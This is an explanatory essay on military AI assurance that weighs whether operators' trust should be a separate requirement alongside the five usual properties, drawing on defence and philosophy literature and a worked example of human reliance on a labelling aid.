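# Should trust be a separate requirement in military AI assurance?

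## What military AI assurance asks for, and where trust enters

Military AI assurance is the work of giving a responsible authority justified confidence that an AI system is fit for a stated use. These systems recognise targets in drone footage, steer unmanned vehicles, combine readings from many sensors into one picture, or suggest plans to a headquarters. Commercial firms build much of this technology, and the UK Ministry of Defence's *JSP 936 Part 1* (2024) states that the ministry needs assurance that vendors' products are safe and reliable. Before armed forces field an AI system, they ask for evidence that it is understandable, reliable, controllable, safe and secure. Whether they should also ask for evidence that people trust the system is disputed.

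Kapusta, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems*, define assurance as grounds for sufficient confidence that a system, used within its defined scope, will do what it is meant to do without unacceptable risk throughout its life. They work for the Pentagon's AI office and two American research organisations. Their definition asks only for sufficient confidence because no complex system is free of risk. *Assurance of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Systems* (2021), a short guide from the British defence laboratory Dstl, makes the same point by distinguishing assurance from a guarantee. How much confidence is enough depends on the consequences of failure, how many systems are in use, and for how long. A fleet of transatlantic airliners needs much more than a few systems on a brief trial. More assurance requires more evidence, which costs money.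 With too little assurance, Dstl warns, a force may use a system while it is still unsafe, or wait too long and miss its benefits.

### Who has to be assured

In *Trust, Trustworthiness, and Assurance of AI and Autonomy* (2021), Tate, an analyst at the Institute for Defense Analyses, objects to talk of "building trust" that doesn't say whose trust is meant. Tate distinguishes several groups who face different decisions and need different evidence.

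The acquisition executive decides whether to buy the system, and the commander decides whether to deploy it. Both need assurance in the strict sense, meaning enough justified confidence to authorise its use in specified contexts. The operator repeatedly makes a smaller decision, which an article in War on the Rocks, a defence magazine, describes as the choice, in the moment, between a new tool and a set of laminated checklists. Tate names a different goal for operators, appropriate reliance, which means accepting the system's output when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. Reliance is what a person does, while trust is an attitude. Interface design, training and familiarity all affect appropriate reliance, so testing alone cannot secure it.

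Lawmakers decide whether to fund the programme and need a justification for the money. The public does not authorise anything directly, but the Pentagon wants people to believe that the system serves national security within acceptable ethical limits. Evidence that persuades one group may mean nothing to another. Tate gives an example from civil aviation. When American Airlines brought back the Boeing 737 Max, it publicised that the captain's wife and the first officer's mother were on the first flight, which might matter to a nervous passenger but would tell a regulator nothing.

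### Requirements and assurance cases

A requirement states what a system must do or be, in terms that a test or inspection can verify. The *Data Item Description*, a US defence template for system specifications, defines requirements as a system's characteristics that are "conditions for its acceptance", and requires each to be worded so that an objective test can be defined for it. *MIL-STD-961E*, the Department of Defense standard for writing specifications, requires "shall" for binding provisions and prohibits indefinite words such as "suitable" and "adequate".

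One example of a requirement, from a 2010 symposium of INCOSE, the professional society of systems engineers, is that a product "shall have an operational availability" of 97.5% when it first becomes operational. Engineers can check this by recording the hours the product is available. "Operators shall have adequate trust in the system" would not be an acceptable requirement, because "adequate" is on the list of barred words and nobody could tell what result would satisfy it.

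Machine learning makes requirements harder to write. Dstl points out that training data partly express the requirement. Developers supply labelled pictures of tanks instead of writing down what a tank looks like. A broad aim such as "find enemy armour" is then only loosely connected to the detailed behaviour that a tester can check.

An assurance case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a claim about a system holds in a stated context. For example, the system might be a program that marks armoured vehicles in drone images for an analyst to confirm.

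- **Claim:** in daylight and clear weather, the program finds at least 90 of every 100 armoured vehicles in view.
- **Argument:** the test images represent those conditions, because they come from the same sensor and the same kinds of terrain, and the developers kept them out of the training data.
- **Evidence:** in a trial on 2,000 such images, the program found 93 of every 100 vehicles.

A good case also contains the results of attempts to make the system fail. Dstl advises that a team which finds no negative evidence has probably not looked hard enough. Suppose the program finds only 40 of every 100 vehicles in fog. The developers can retrain it, or exclude fog from its scope and add a claim that the program warns the analyst when visibility drops. The new claim needs its own argument and trial.

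Kapusta and colleagues base their whole process on claims of this kind. The top-level claim, which is the same for every system, is that within its scope the system will "achieve its intended outcomes without introducing unacceptable risks" throughout its life. The work has three phases.

1. **Prepare.** Developers describe the mission need and the scope of use, including foreseeable misuse. They break the top claim into smaller ones and settle what evidence each needs and how reviewers will accept it.
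2. **Establish.** Developers and assessors test, analyse the results, fix what they find and test the fixes, as often as necessary. The phase ends when the designated reviewers accept the case for the top claim.
3. **Maintain.** After fielding, the responsible staff monitor the system. They reassess it at regular intervals, after major changes, and when an unexpected risk appears.

The framework contains no pass marks. Developers set the criteria by which stakeholders express their confidence. A system counts as assured once the "relevant stakeholders" have enough confidence in the top claim and have accepted the case for it, so the last step already depends on a human attitude. The definition leaves open whether operators are among these stakeholders.

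### The five properties

No single authority has settled the definitions of all five. The fullest published definitions for defence are in the annex to the European Defence Agency's *Trustworthiness for AI in Defence* (2025). Ward, Stanley and colleagues compiled a second set in *The AI Assurance Landscape* (2024) after reviewing about 50 assurance documents. They did this work for MITRE, a non-profit that does research for the US government.

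**Understandability** is the degree to which people can make sense of what a system does and why. The European Defence Agency covers it under two headings, interpretability (which it equates with comprehensibility and understandability) and explainability (the ability to explain how the system arrived at an output). Under "comprehensible", Ward and colleagues say that users should get enough information to judge the system's outputs or anticipate its behaviour. For example, if planning software routes a convoy away from a bridge, a staff officer should be able to find out whether the reason is the bridge's load limit or a report of mines. As evidence, the agency suggests measuring how well the system's explanations answer a fixed set of questions. Trials in which operators predict the system's next action would also provide evidence.

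**Reliability** means that the system behaves as intended and gives correct outputs consistently while in operation. Browne and Bailey (2025), in *Rethinking Technological Readiness in the Era of AI Uncertainty*, give the example of a target-recognition system that excels in clear weather and fails in fog. The agency lists five things to measure:

- performance on data like the training data
- performance on data that differ somewhat from it
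- the ability to notice data that differ greatly
- the accuracy of the system's own confidence estimates
- resistance to inputs that an adversary has altered

**Controllability**, in the agency's words, "allows a human or another external agent to intervene in the system's functioning". An operator who learns of a cease-fire must be able to call off a loitering munition, a weapon that circles over an area until it finds a target. The annex also contains a five-step scale of autonomy for weapons. On the fourth step, the program selects and engages targets while a human supervisor can abort, and on the fifth, no human takes part after activation. Evidence could come from repeated demonstrations that the abort command works within a set time, including over a poor radio link.

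Ward and colleagues call a system **safe** if it does not lead to a state that endangers "human life, health, property, or the environment". An unmanned supply truck that drives among soldiers on foot has to meet that standard. The usual evidence is a hazard analysis, in which engineers list what could go wrong and rate each mishap by severity and probability, along with trials of the measures that reduce the risk. The agency's annex does not define safety, though its chapter on safety properties covers self-protection, autonomy, certification and sovereignty.

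**Security** is resistance to unauthorised activity. The agency splits it into confidentiality (outsiders cannot read the information), integrity (nobody has altered or corrupted the data) and availability (authorised users can get at the system when they need it). An enemy who slips doctored images into a recogniser's training data attacks its integrity. Penetration tests and attacks by a friendly "red team" supply evidence, as do digital fingerprints that reveal any change to a model. For availability the agency gives a formula:

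availability = mean time to failure / (mean time to failure + mean time to recovery)

A system that runs for 390 hours on average before it fails, and takes 10 hours to recover, scores 390/400, or 97.5%.

The properties overlap. Kapusta and colleagues describe a robot whose mechanical parts satisfy a safety board, while a separate security team tests only for familiar software flaws. An adversary could still make the robot move dangerously by feeding its sensors a crafted pattern. Neither the board nor the security team would find this fault, even if each did its own review properly.

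A list of five is also selective. Ward and colleagues list 11 categories and 66 more specific needs, including privacy and accountability. Their diagram places "Trustworthy AI" above all the categories, but their glossary has no entry for trust. Browne and Bailey, by contrast, propose five "gates" before deployment, and the last, human readiness, covers operators' training and how well their trust fits the system.

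### Three answers, and what turns on them

The outcome view holds that trust should not be a separate requirement, because it results from the other five properties. Once developers have shown that a system has these, the people concerned will have what they need to trust it. The separate-requirement view holds that trust needs its own requirement, evidence and test. *Trust in AI*, a paper from the London defence institute RUSI, draws on earlier work by the firm QinetiQ that treated trust as "an essential requirement for military adaptability". A third view requires operators to rely on the system appropriately, but does not require the attitude of trust.

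Part of the disagreement is about whether a separate trust requirement is necessary. NASA's checklist for requirements writers includes the line "If it is not necessary, it is not a requirement." A sixth requirement adds nothing if trust follows whenever the five properties are present. But if a system can have all five and its operators still switch it off, or follow it when it is wrong, the list is missing something.

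In a trial of the invented vehicle-finding program, the three answers would lead to different measurements and different grounds for refusal.

| Position | What testers measure | What could block acceptance |
|---|---|---|
| Trust is an outcome | The five properties | A failure on any of the five |
| Trust is a requirement | The five properties, and the analysts' trust | Also: trust outside the required range, even if the program passes everything else |
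| Appropriate reliance is the requirement | The five properties, and how often analysts accept correct markings and reject wrong ones | Also: too many wrong markings accepted or right ones rejected, however the analysts feel about the program |

The two lower rows cost more at the testing stage because they require trained analysts and enough of their time. A reliance trial also needs images that the program gets wrong and for which the testers know the right answer. Under the U.S. Code's *Title 10*, as amended to 2021, funds for the system under test pay for the main operational tests, which use typical crews in realistic conditions. A programme manager therefore has a direct interest in keeping the list short. If trust is left off the list, units whose operators misuse the system would probably have to pay for more training later.

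Under the same law, a major weapon programme may not go beyond low-rate initial production, its first limited run, until it has completed initial operational testing. Computer modelling or simulation alone does not count. The Pentagon's Director of Operational Test and Evaluation must also report to the Secretary of Defense and to Congress on whether the tests were adequate and whether the tested items are "effective and suitable for combat". The programme cannot move past low-rate production until the report is submitted, but the report need not be favourable. The department can also put a system into operational use before that point, and the report must then follow as soon as practicable.

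A requirement in the specification has a more direct effect, because the buyer can refuse a system that fails it. Trust can also be part of testing without being a requirement. In its guidebook for testing AI-enabled systems, the Department of Defense (2025) lists calibrated trust, meaning trust that matches what the system deserves, as a critical area for developmental testing, which serves a system's builders. Browne and Bailey would give their gates more weight, letting a low score on some of them stop deployment until the developers correct it. But they accept that a force with an urgent need may field a system that only partly meets one criterion, provided the shortfall is known and the force has a plan to limit the risk.

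## Trust, trustworthiness and reliance

Trustworthiness is a property of the system, the degree to which it deserves people's dependence for a given task and context. Trust is an attitude, a person's willingness to depend on the system under uncertainty and risk. Reliance is accepting or acting on the system's output, whatever the person thinks of it. A tester who sets out to measure trust could end up measuring trustworthiness or reliance instead. A good score on one of the three doesn't guarantee a good score on the others, so a requirement has to state which one it covers.

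Policy documents often promote trustworthy AI without defining trust. In *What does it mean for AI to be 'trustworthy'?*, Assaad gives the examples of the EU's AI Act, a US executive order on AI and Australia's framework for AI in government. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, defines trust for defence as a person's confidence that a system's conclusions are reliable and that it can accomplish its tasks. This definition omits what the person stands to lose, which most researchers treat as essential to trust.

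### Two definitions of trust

The two definitions researchers cite most often differ on whether trust is an attitude or an intention. *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, 1995), which is about people who work together, defines trust as "the willingness of a party to be vulnerable" to another party's actions, in the expectation that the other will do something that matters to the first. This willingness must not depend on being able to monitor or control the other party. An analyst who accepts a program's markings only because there is time to check each one does not trust the program in this sense.

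Mayer and colleagues also separate trust from predictability. If a boss always punishes whoever brings bad news, staff can predict the punishment, so they keep quiet. Similarly, a crew may know precisely how a drone misbehaves in a crosswind and refuse to fly it near their own troops.

Their definition applies to a trustee seen as acting with a will of its own. Lee and See's *Trust in automation* (2004) adapted the idea to machines, defining trust as "the attitude that an agent will help achieve an individual's goals" when the situation is uncertain and the individual is vulnerable. Mayer and colleagues had named ability, integrity and benevolence as grounds for trust, but a machine has no intentions that could be benevolent. *Collaborative human-AI trust (CHAI-T)*, by McGrath, Duenser and colleagues (2024), describes how Lee and See recast the three as performance, process and purpose, where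 purpose refers to what the designer intended. An analyst working with the vehicle-finding program could look at its hit rate (performance), which image features it responds to (process), and whether its makers designed it for this sort of terrain and enemy (purpose).

Lee and See treat trust as an attitude that influences reliance but does not determine it. Beliefs about a system lead to this attitude, which helps to form an intention to rely on the system, and the intention may lead to action. Workload, the effort of switching the system on and confidence in one's own skill also affect the intention, and a shortage of time can stop someone from carrying it out.

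*Trust Us* (Wisniewski, Ting and Matzen, 2024), a paper from Sandia National Laboratories, combines the two definitions. It calls Lee and See's version of trust "perceived trustworthiness". A person weighs this against the perceived risk of doing without the machine, and the result is the willingness that Mayer and colleagues call trust. In the paper's example, a driver says that the car's navigation system finds the best route in rush hour, but stays on the usual road.

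The definition of trust affects what counts as evidence that a requirement has been met. A questionnaire can record trust if it is defined as an attitude, but if it is defined as a willingness to be vulnerable, testers have to give operators a real choice with something at stake. Wisniewski and colleagues warn that a question such as "To what degree do you trust the AI?" measures only the attitude. A system could therefore pass a requirement that specifies only "trust" because analysts rate it highly, even if they would not act on its output.

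### Cases that pull the three apart

People can rely on a system they don't trust. An air-defence operator with fourteen aircraft on the screen and a few seconds for each might distrust the software that labels them because it mislabelled a transport aircraft last week. With no time to check, the operator accepts every label anyway. Mayer and colleagues describe a similar pattern between people, who cooperate with a colleague they distrust because they have no alternative or because a powerful manager would punish any betrayal. Devitt (2018) finds the same pattern among users of online services, who know that companies may share their data but use the services anyway.

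The log from this operator's shift would look like that of someone who fully trusted the software. If testers inferred trust from acceptance, a system would be more likely to pass when its crews were overworked.

Operators can also trust a system without using it. Suppose a patrol leader trusts a route planner but has two minutes to choose a route, and the planner takes four minutes to set up. Lee and See describe operators who trust the automation and intend to use it, but don't because they lack the time or the effort outweighs the benefit. The planner would score well on a trust questionnaire, although the force has gained nothing from buying it.

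Disuse also deprives operators of experience that could build their trust. Lee and See point out that this effect depends on the type of automation. Operators can watch how well a program highlights targets while they continue to search for themselves, but they cannot see how well an automatic controller runs a pump unless they let it run the pump.

In the last case, a system has succeeded by luck. Suppose the vehicle-finding program has learned to detect fresh tracks in mud, and every mission so far has taken place in a wet spring. It has found every vehicle, so the analysts trust it and rely on it. But it is not trustworthy for its stated use, because its specification covers all seasons and it would miss most vehicles on dry ground.

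Even without a hidden flaw of this kind, a short run of successes is weak evidence that a system is reliable. A system with a 90% chance of success on each mission has a 35% chance of ten successes in a row (0.9 to the power of 10) and a 12% chance of twenty. *Adaptable robots, ethics, and trust* (2024) describes trust based only on past performance as "naïve", because it depends on the assumption that the future will resemble the past. Under the approach in *Justifying Our Credences in the Trustworthiness of AI Systems* (2024), whether someone's confidence in a system is justified depends on the reliability of the process that produced it. If one commander was sure of the vehicle-finder after a lucky run of successes in spring, and another was equally sure after trials on both wet and dry ground, only the second would be justified.

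Neither a questionnaire nor a log of accepted markings would reveal the lucky program's flaw, because the operators' attitude and behaviour are what a buyer would hope for. Only tests of the program itself can find the flaw. So even people who want a requirement for trust cannot substitute it for any of the five properties.

### Whether anyone can trust a machine

Some philosophers object to the idea of trusting a machine. Much of the dispute goes back to Baier's *Trust and Antitrust* (1986), which opens with ordinary cases of handing over something one cares about. Nobody can guard a stamp collection at all times, for example, so its owner must sometimes leave it with someone else. Baier defines trust as reliance on another's goodwill. When things go wrong, a person who trusted can feel betrayed, whereas a person who merely relied can only be disappointed.

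*In AI We Trust* (Ryan, 2020) applies this distinction to AI by comparing three accounts of trust. All three include confidence that the trustee will do something, a belief that the trustee is competent to do it, and vulnerability if the trustee fails.

- The rational account stops there. Trust is a prediction, and the trustee's motives don't matter.
- The affective account adds goodwill. The trustee acts partly because someone is counting on them.
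- The normative account adds commitment. The trustee ought to act as expected, and others can rightly blame them for a failure.

Ryan argues that AI fails the affective and normative accounts of trust because it has no feelings and cannot bear responsibility. AI does satisfy the rational account, but Ryan denies that that account describes trust at all. Ryan gives the example of a sexist employer who treats women on the staff well only for fear of legal sanctions. The women can rely on the employer's conduct, but it would be odd to say that they trust the employer. Ryan also worries that calling AI trustworthy shifts responsibility away from the people who build and use it.

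If Ryan is right, operators would be making a mistake by following the requirement "operators shall trust the system". A force could still require reliance, and it could ask for a kind of trust Ryan accepts, which is trust in the manufacturer, the commander and others responsible for the system. But Ryan's argument does not settle what testers should measure. Confidence, perceived competence and vulnerability are close to what Lee and See mean by trust, and a force can ask whether its operators have the right amount of them, whatever it calls them.

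Ordinary speech counts against Ryan's view that trust requires the possibility of betrayal. *Trustworthy AI* (2024), a reply to commentators, gives the example of people who say they trust their own well-maintained car and distrust a neighbour's old one, which has not passed a safety test in years. If Ryan's view is right, these people are wrong about their own attitudes, and its defenders have to explain why so many make the same error. Ryan answers that such trust is misplaced.

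Another reply keeps the idea of obligation but drops the need for goodwill. *Beyond the algorithm* (2026) discusses Simion and Kelp's account, on which being trustworthy means being disposed to fulfil one's obligations. On this account, a machine's obligations come from its functions, both those its designer intended and those that emerge from a history of successful performance. If an army adopted this account, most of a system's obligations would already be in its specification, so requiring trustworthiness separately would add little.

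Roff and Danks (2018), in *Trust but Verify*, apply the dispute to the battlefield. They accept that people can trust artefacts in a sense that depends only on predictability and reliability. In their slides for a talk, *How to (Not) Trust an Autonomous Weapons System*, they call this "thin" trust, which means knowing what the thing will do. Thin trust works in known conditions, and it is all soldiers need to have in a rifle or a truck. Between comrades they need "thick" trust, which means knowing why the other person acts. Battles change quickly and training cannot cover every situation, so a soldier has to judge what a comrade would do in a new one.

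The weapons that Roff and Danks have in mind select and engage targets without an operator's intervention, respond to changes in context and make plans that reach beyond the immediate goal. Such a weapon can do something new even in familiar conditions, so soldiers struggle to know what it will do. It also has no human beliefs or desires from which they could work out why. More autonomy would then lead to less trust. The slides suggest three remedies, which a force could combine:

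- a specialist handler, like those who work with military animals
- training with the whole unit, in boot camp or on low-stakes missions
- a new development and acquisition process, so that everyone understands the weapon and its uses

On this view, the content of a trust requirement depends on the system. Thin trust needs evidence of predictable behaviour, which reliability tests can supply. Thick trust would need evidence from units that have trained with the weapon. Roff and Danks argue that current acquisition and training offer no way to develop such trust.

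Many military systems are much more like equipment than comrades. According to an article from the US Army War College, computational reliability is an acceptable standard of trust for programs that identify enemy vehicles, because operators can in principle check an identification and retrain a faulty program. Software meant to improve a headquarters' decisions is harder to judge because, as the article notes, it is easier to measure whether a staff decides faster than whether it decides better.

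Wood (2026), in *AI, Trust, and Teaming*, rejects a single scale for trust. Wood draws on research by Malle and Ullman, who found that the words people use about trust fall into two groups. Performance trust concerns whether something is reliable and capable, and moral trust concerns whether it is sincere and ethical. A weapon might find and hit vehicles very reliably while taking no account of civilians nearby. Another might strike less reliably because its safeguards make it hold fire. Wood also describes a highly lethal drone that a regular army fighting a similar opponent would trust, but that peacekeepers would not, because their mission is different.

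A requirement should therefore specify the mission. Moral trust may not need its own requirement, since developers could turn much of it into ordinary safety requirements. For example, they could require the weapon to hold fire when its sensors detect a civilian within a set distance, which testers can check without asking anyone whether they trust the weapon.

Whichever account is right, people cannot trust on command, because they need a reason first. *Before and beyond trust* quotes Baier's description of "Trust me!" as an invitation that most of us "cannot accept at will". A commander can order a crew to use a system but not to trust it, so a trust requirement could bind only those who design the system and train the crew. More trust is also not always better. In *The Tanner Lectures on Human Values*, Baier says the value of trust depends on whether the people involved share a worthwhile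 enterprise.

### Warranted trust

People may trust a system highly for reasons unrelated to how good it is. *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Jacovi and Miller, 2020) therefore asks what caused the trust. It defines a "contract" as a stated behaviour that the user expects from the system in a given context. A system is trustworthy to a contract if it can keep it. A person trusts the system to keep that contract if they believe it can and accept being vulnerable to what it does. If the person sees no risk, there is no trust, so experiments with trivial tasks cannot measure it.

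On their definition, trust is warranted if the system's trustworthiness caused it. In principle, changing the system's ability to keep the contract would therefore change the person's trust. Suppose analysts trust the vehicle-finder because its map display looks good. A well-funded programme can pay for both a good display and a good model, so the two often occur together, but the display doesn't make the model accurate. If the model got worse and the display stayed the same, the analysts would trust the vehicle-finder as much as before. Their trust is therefore unwarranted, even if the vehicle-finder has never failed them.

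Jacovi and Miller turn this into a procedure in which testers measure trust, change how good the system is, and measure trust again. Suppose analysts rate their trust in the vehicle-finder at 80 out of 100, and testers then substitute a version that misses half the vehicles. If the rating fell to 40 after further trials, that would suggest much of the original trust came from the system's performance. If it fell only to 78, something else was probably responsible.

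The second result needs care because analysts can react only to a change they notice, and in a short trial they may never learn which vehicles the program missed. Testers would have to give analysts the kind of feedback they would get in service, and enough of it for them to notice a change.

A requirement based on this account would specify the contract and cover both trust that responds to the system's real ability and warranted distrust. If the program fails in fog, analysts should stop trusting it in fog. Requiring only high trust would have the opposite effect, because a developer could meet that requirement by improving the display.

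### Calibrated trust and appropriate reliance

Some writers use "warranted" and "calibrated" interchangeably, but whether trust is warranted depends on its cause, while trust is calibrated when its level matches the system's trustworthiness in the situation at hand. An analyst who trusts a good program because its map display is impressive may happen to trust it exactly as much as it deserves, in which case the trust is calibrated but not warranted.

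Lee and See define overtrust as trust that exceeds a system's capabilities, and distrust as trust that falls short of them. They cite the cruise ship Royal Majesty as an example of overtrust. Its navigation system malfunctioned and the crew did not intervene, so the ship drifted off course for 24 hours and ran aground. Operators in some paper mills, by contrast, distrusted automatic controllers and rejected them, losing much of their benefit. Lee and See therefore advise developers to "design for appropriate trust not greater trust".

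They add two measures of how well trust fits a system. Resolution is how finely a person's trust distinguishes between levels of capability. With poor resolution, a large drop in accuracy produces only a small drop in trust. Specificity is how closely trust is tied to a particular function or moment. An operator with high functional specificity might trust a drone's navigation but distrust its target recognition. With high temporal specificity, the operator's trust in target recognition would fall when smoke covers the road and recover when the smoke clears.

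Tate's goal for operators is appropriate reliance, which concerns individual outputs. Operators fall short of it when they accept wrong outputs (over-reliance) or reject correct ones (under-reliance).

Calibrated trust does not guarantee appropriate reliance. One reason, according to Wisniewski and colleagues, is that a sensible decision to use a machine also depends on the alternative. A driver may judge a navigation system perfectly and still follow it when the usual road is better, because they have too little confidence in their own sense of direction. Wisniewski and colleagues would assess the driver's decision by the chances of gain and loss with and without the machine. Appropriate reliance, as defined here, instead depends on whether each output was right. An operator who follows an excellent aid when it errs, with nothing to suggest an error, has over-relied even though the decision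 was reasonable, so a realistic pass mark cannot require perfect reliance.

### A worked example

Suppose an operator has to label each vehicle on a screen as friendly or hostile. Alone, the operator is right 80% of the time. A computer aid is right 90% of the time. Their errors are independent, so the operator's being wrong about a vehicle makes it no more or less likely that the aid is wrong about it too. Every vehicle then belongs to one of four groups:

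- both are right: 0.8 × 0.9 = 72%
- only the aid is right: 0.2 × 0.9 = 18%
- only the operator is right: 0.8 × 0.1 = 8%
- neither is right: 0.2 × 0.1 = 2%

With only two possible labels, the operator and the aid agree whenever both are right or both are wrong. Assume that the operator keeps the shared answer in those cases. Reliance then makes a difference only in the 26% of cases where the two disagree. Let *a* be the share of the 18% in which the operator accepts the aid's correct label, and *b* the share of the 8% in which the operator accepts its wrong one. The accuracy of the human-machine team is:

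team accuracy = 0.72 + 0.18*a* + 0.08(1 − *b*)

Now suppose the enemy jams the aid's sensors and its accuracy falls to 60%, while the operator still sees as well as before. Both are right in 48% of cases, only the aid in 12%, only the operator in 32% and neither in 8%. The formula becomes 0.48 + 0.12*a* + 0.32(1 − *b*).

| What the operator does in a disagreement | *a* | *b* | Team accuracy, aid at 90% | Team accuracy, aid jammed to 60% |
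|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never defers to the aid | 0 | 0 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Always defers | 1 | 1 | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| Accepts nine times in ten, whether the aid is right or wrong | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.89 | 0.62 |
| Usually accepts right labels and rejects wrong ones | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.928 | 0.832 |
| Always accepts right labels and rejects wrong ones | 1 | 0 | 0.98 | 0.92 |

In each of the two accuracy columns, the aid is the same and only the operator's reliance on it differs. Testing the aid alone would give 90% for every row of the first column and 60% for every row of the second. Yet the team's accuracy ranges from 80% to 98% before the jamming and from 60% to 92% during it.

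The operator who accepts nine labels in ten does slightly worse than one who always defers, although this operator looks well calibrated because the aid is right nine times in ten. When *a* and *b* are equal, the first formula reduces to 0.80 + 0.10*a*, which cannot exceed 0.90. Only an operator who can tell the aid's correct labels from its wrong ones can do better than the aid alone. For instance, an operator who accepts 80% of the correct labels must reject more than 45% of the wrong ones to do so.

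Testers can't measure this ability just by counting how often an operator accepts the aid's labels. They also have to know which labels were right. The operator in the fourth row defers in 16 of every 26 disagreements before the jamming, and the team scores 0.928. If an operator deferred equally often but at random, the team would score only about 0.86.

Jamming makes the difference much larger. The team whose operator accepts nine labels in ten falls from 0.89 to 0.62, well below what the operator could do alone. This operator's trust has low temporal specificity because it still reflects how the aid performed before the jamming. The team in the fourth row falls only to 0.832, assuming the operator can still tell right labels from wrong ones as well as before. That assumption may be optimistic, since jamming could also remove the cues the operator was using.

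The figures also depend on the operator and the aid making errors independently. Suppose the aid is right about every vehicle that the operator gets right, and about half of the rest. The operator is still 80% accurate and the aid 90%, but the operator is never right when the aid is wrong. The best possible team accuracy drops from 0.98 to 0.90, and the operator should always defer to the aid. Testers need to know how much the two sets of errors overlap before they decide how much reliance to ask for.

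Where the errors do differ, the operator needs some sign of which labels to doubt, such as a confidence score that falls when the aid is likely to be wrong, or a warning that something is jamming its sensors. Jacovi and Miller similarly describe trust in a model's correctness as depending less on its overall accuracy than on whether the user can see the patterns that separate its correct answers from its errors. They imagine a model that is right only half the time on a two-way task, no better than chance, with an explanation that shows which kinds of cases it tends to get right. A user could trust it on those cases and ignore it on the others.

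## The argument that trust is an outcome

People who hold the outcome view want armed forces to leave trust off the list of requirements. Their argument has four premises:

1. A requirement must describe something that the supplier can build and a tester can verify.
2. Trust is a state of a person, and it differs between people.
3. Trust can rise or fall without any change to the system.
4. If developers show the five properties to the right people, warranted trust follows.

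The first three premises suggest that trust would make a bad requirement, and the fourth suggests that a force loses nothing by omitting it. Someone could reject the fourth and still oppose a trust requirement, for example because they think training is a better way to deal with trust. Tate, whose 2021 paper is the fullest defence text on this side, takes a position like this.

### Trustworthy, trusted and assured

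Tate calls a system trustworthy to the extent that it meets three criteria:

- When people employ it correctly, it dependably does its intended job well.
- When people employ it correctly, it dependably avoids doing undesirable things.
- The people who are meant to work with it will dependably employ it correctly.

The third criterion is needed because people may be unable to work with a system that functions as designed. Tate gives the example of a self-driving car that leaves its driver idle for hours and then needs sudden, decisive action. People are very bad at monitoring a task they take no part in, so this car would fail the criterion however well it drove.

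Software for interpreting medical images helped doctors find cancers in controlled experiments, but in clinics it raised costs without improving detection rates, and some patient outcomes were worse. One explanation is the "laboratory effect", in which people behave differently when they know they are in an experiment. A force could therefore test a system with real operators and still misjudge how they would use it in service.

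A system may be trustworthy and have its operators' trust but still not be ready for use, because the authorities who permit its use also have to know that it is trustworthy. Tate calls a system assured only when they know this. Suppose the vehicle-finding program works equally well on wet and dry ground, but its developers have tested it only on wet ground. It is trustworthy in both conditions, and the analysts may trust it in both, but nobody has assured it for dry ground.

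Tate compares machine learning to early civil engineering, when it was often easier to build a bridge than to know how much weight it could carry. Until the evidence improves, a military has to choose between fielding systems whose trustworthiness is unknown and holding back systems that may be good.

### The case against "building in" trust

Tate argues that it is "simply wrong" to think design choices and testing can build any important kind of trust into an AI system. Executives and researchers often say that developers should build trust in, and Tate quotes the technology chief of GE Digital and the head of the consultancy Booz Allen Hamilton. A watchmaker working alone can make a watch accurate, but appropriate trust often takes trial and error with customers and users, who have to discover how to use the system and which of its workings they need to see.

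Tate has a similar objection to the idea that transparency produces trust. The explanation that helps an operator rely on a system appropriately is generally not the one that satisfies a regulator. Calling a system transparent obscures this difference, because it compares the system to a window, through which every observer sees the same thing.

One target of this criticism is the "Trust V", which Palmer, Selwyn and Zwillinger of the defence contractor Raytheon describe in a chapter of *Robust Intelligence and Trust in Autonomous Systems* (Mittu, Sofge and colleagues, 2016). The name comes from a standard systems engineering diagram. Down the left side of the V, engineers break the system's specification into specifications for smaller and smaller parts. Up the right side, they test the system against those specifications and then check that it works in its intended environment.

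The Trust V adds trust-building techniques to the stages of this process. Palmer and colleagues arrange them in a grid, with the stages along one side and 18 "trust dimensions" along the other. Nine dimensions are attributes of automated systems, such as reliability, understandability and whether the operator can redirect the system. Eight concern autonomy, such as the ability to learn or to complete a mission against an adversary. The last is whether the system can operate safely in combination with other systems.

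Engineers have to design in early whatever they will need later. For example, if operators are to ask the system why it did something, engineers must record the reasons behind its requirements from the start, because adding them later would probably cost too much.

Palmer and colleagues tried one technique, called "Chatter", on prototype software that detects swarms of small attack boats. Chatter reports when and why the system changes state, and alerts operators to statistically unusual data. Operators choose how often it reports and how much detail it gives. In tests, users were more confident with Chatter than without it, and they wanted to have it. These results describe how users felt and don't show that the extra confidence was justified.

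Part of the dispute with Tate is about words. Palmer and colleagues concede that systems cannot "have trust" and can only be "trustable". They treat trustability as a non-functional requirement, which describes how a system should be rather than what it should do. They leave customers, users and contractors to negotiate which techniques to use, and expect people to trust the finished system only after suitable experience with it. Tate acknowledges that they mean trustworthiness, but objects that talking about building trust into a system makes trust sound automatic. Tate also objects that they don't explain what the negotiation would involve.

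The choice of word also affects what engineers measure. The Trust V includes a measure of the percentage of time that operators choose not to override the system, and Palmer and colleagues read an increase as more trust. In the worked example with the jammed aid, an operator who always deferred to the aid would score 100% on this measure, while the team's accuracy would fall to 60%. Palmer and colleagues do say that operators should trust a system neither too much nor too little, but engineers cannot tell from the override rate alone whether operators are doing either.

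### Claims in place of trust

Tate would replace talk of trust with a finite list of claims. For each claim, the list would give the stakeholders who need it, the argument and evidence that support it, and the level of confidence those stakeholders require. *What Counts as Progress in the T&E of Autonomy?* (Tate, 2019) describes how to plan the testing by working backwards. Planners start with the properties the assurance case should have, then identify the arguments it needs, the evidence for those arguments, the measurements that would supply the evidence, and the instruments for taking those measurements.

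Suppose a draft specification states that the vehicle-finder "shall be trusted". Under Tate's approach, the drafters would first ask who has to trust it and for what decision. The acquisition executive might need the claim that the program finds at least 90 of every 100 armoured vehicles in daylight and clear weather. A commander might need to know that this holds for the terrain and enemy vehicles the unit expects, and might also need a claim about the analysts, such as that they reject most of the program's wrong markings after training.

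The required level of confidence determines how large a trial has to be. A program that finds just under 90% of vehicles still has about a one-in-five chance of finding 93 or more in a trial of 100. It has almost no chance of finding 1,860 or more, also 93%, in a trial of 2,000. The small trial might be enough for a commander who wants to use the program in an exercise, but not for an executive who is buying it for the whole army.

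Claims can also cover matters that requirements tend to miss. Requirements focus on intended behaviour, while stakeholders also want confidence that the system will not produce unintended outcomes, according to the systems-engineering standard ISO/IEC/IEEE 15288. Slides from the NDIA, a US defence-industry association, quote the standard on this point.

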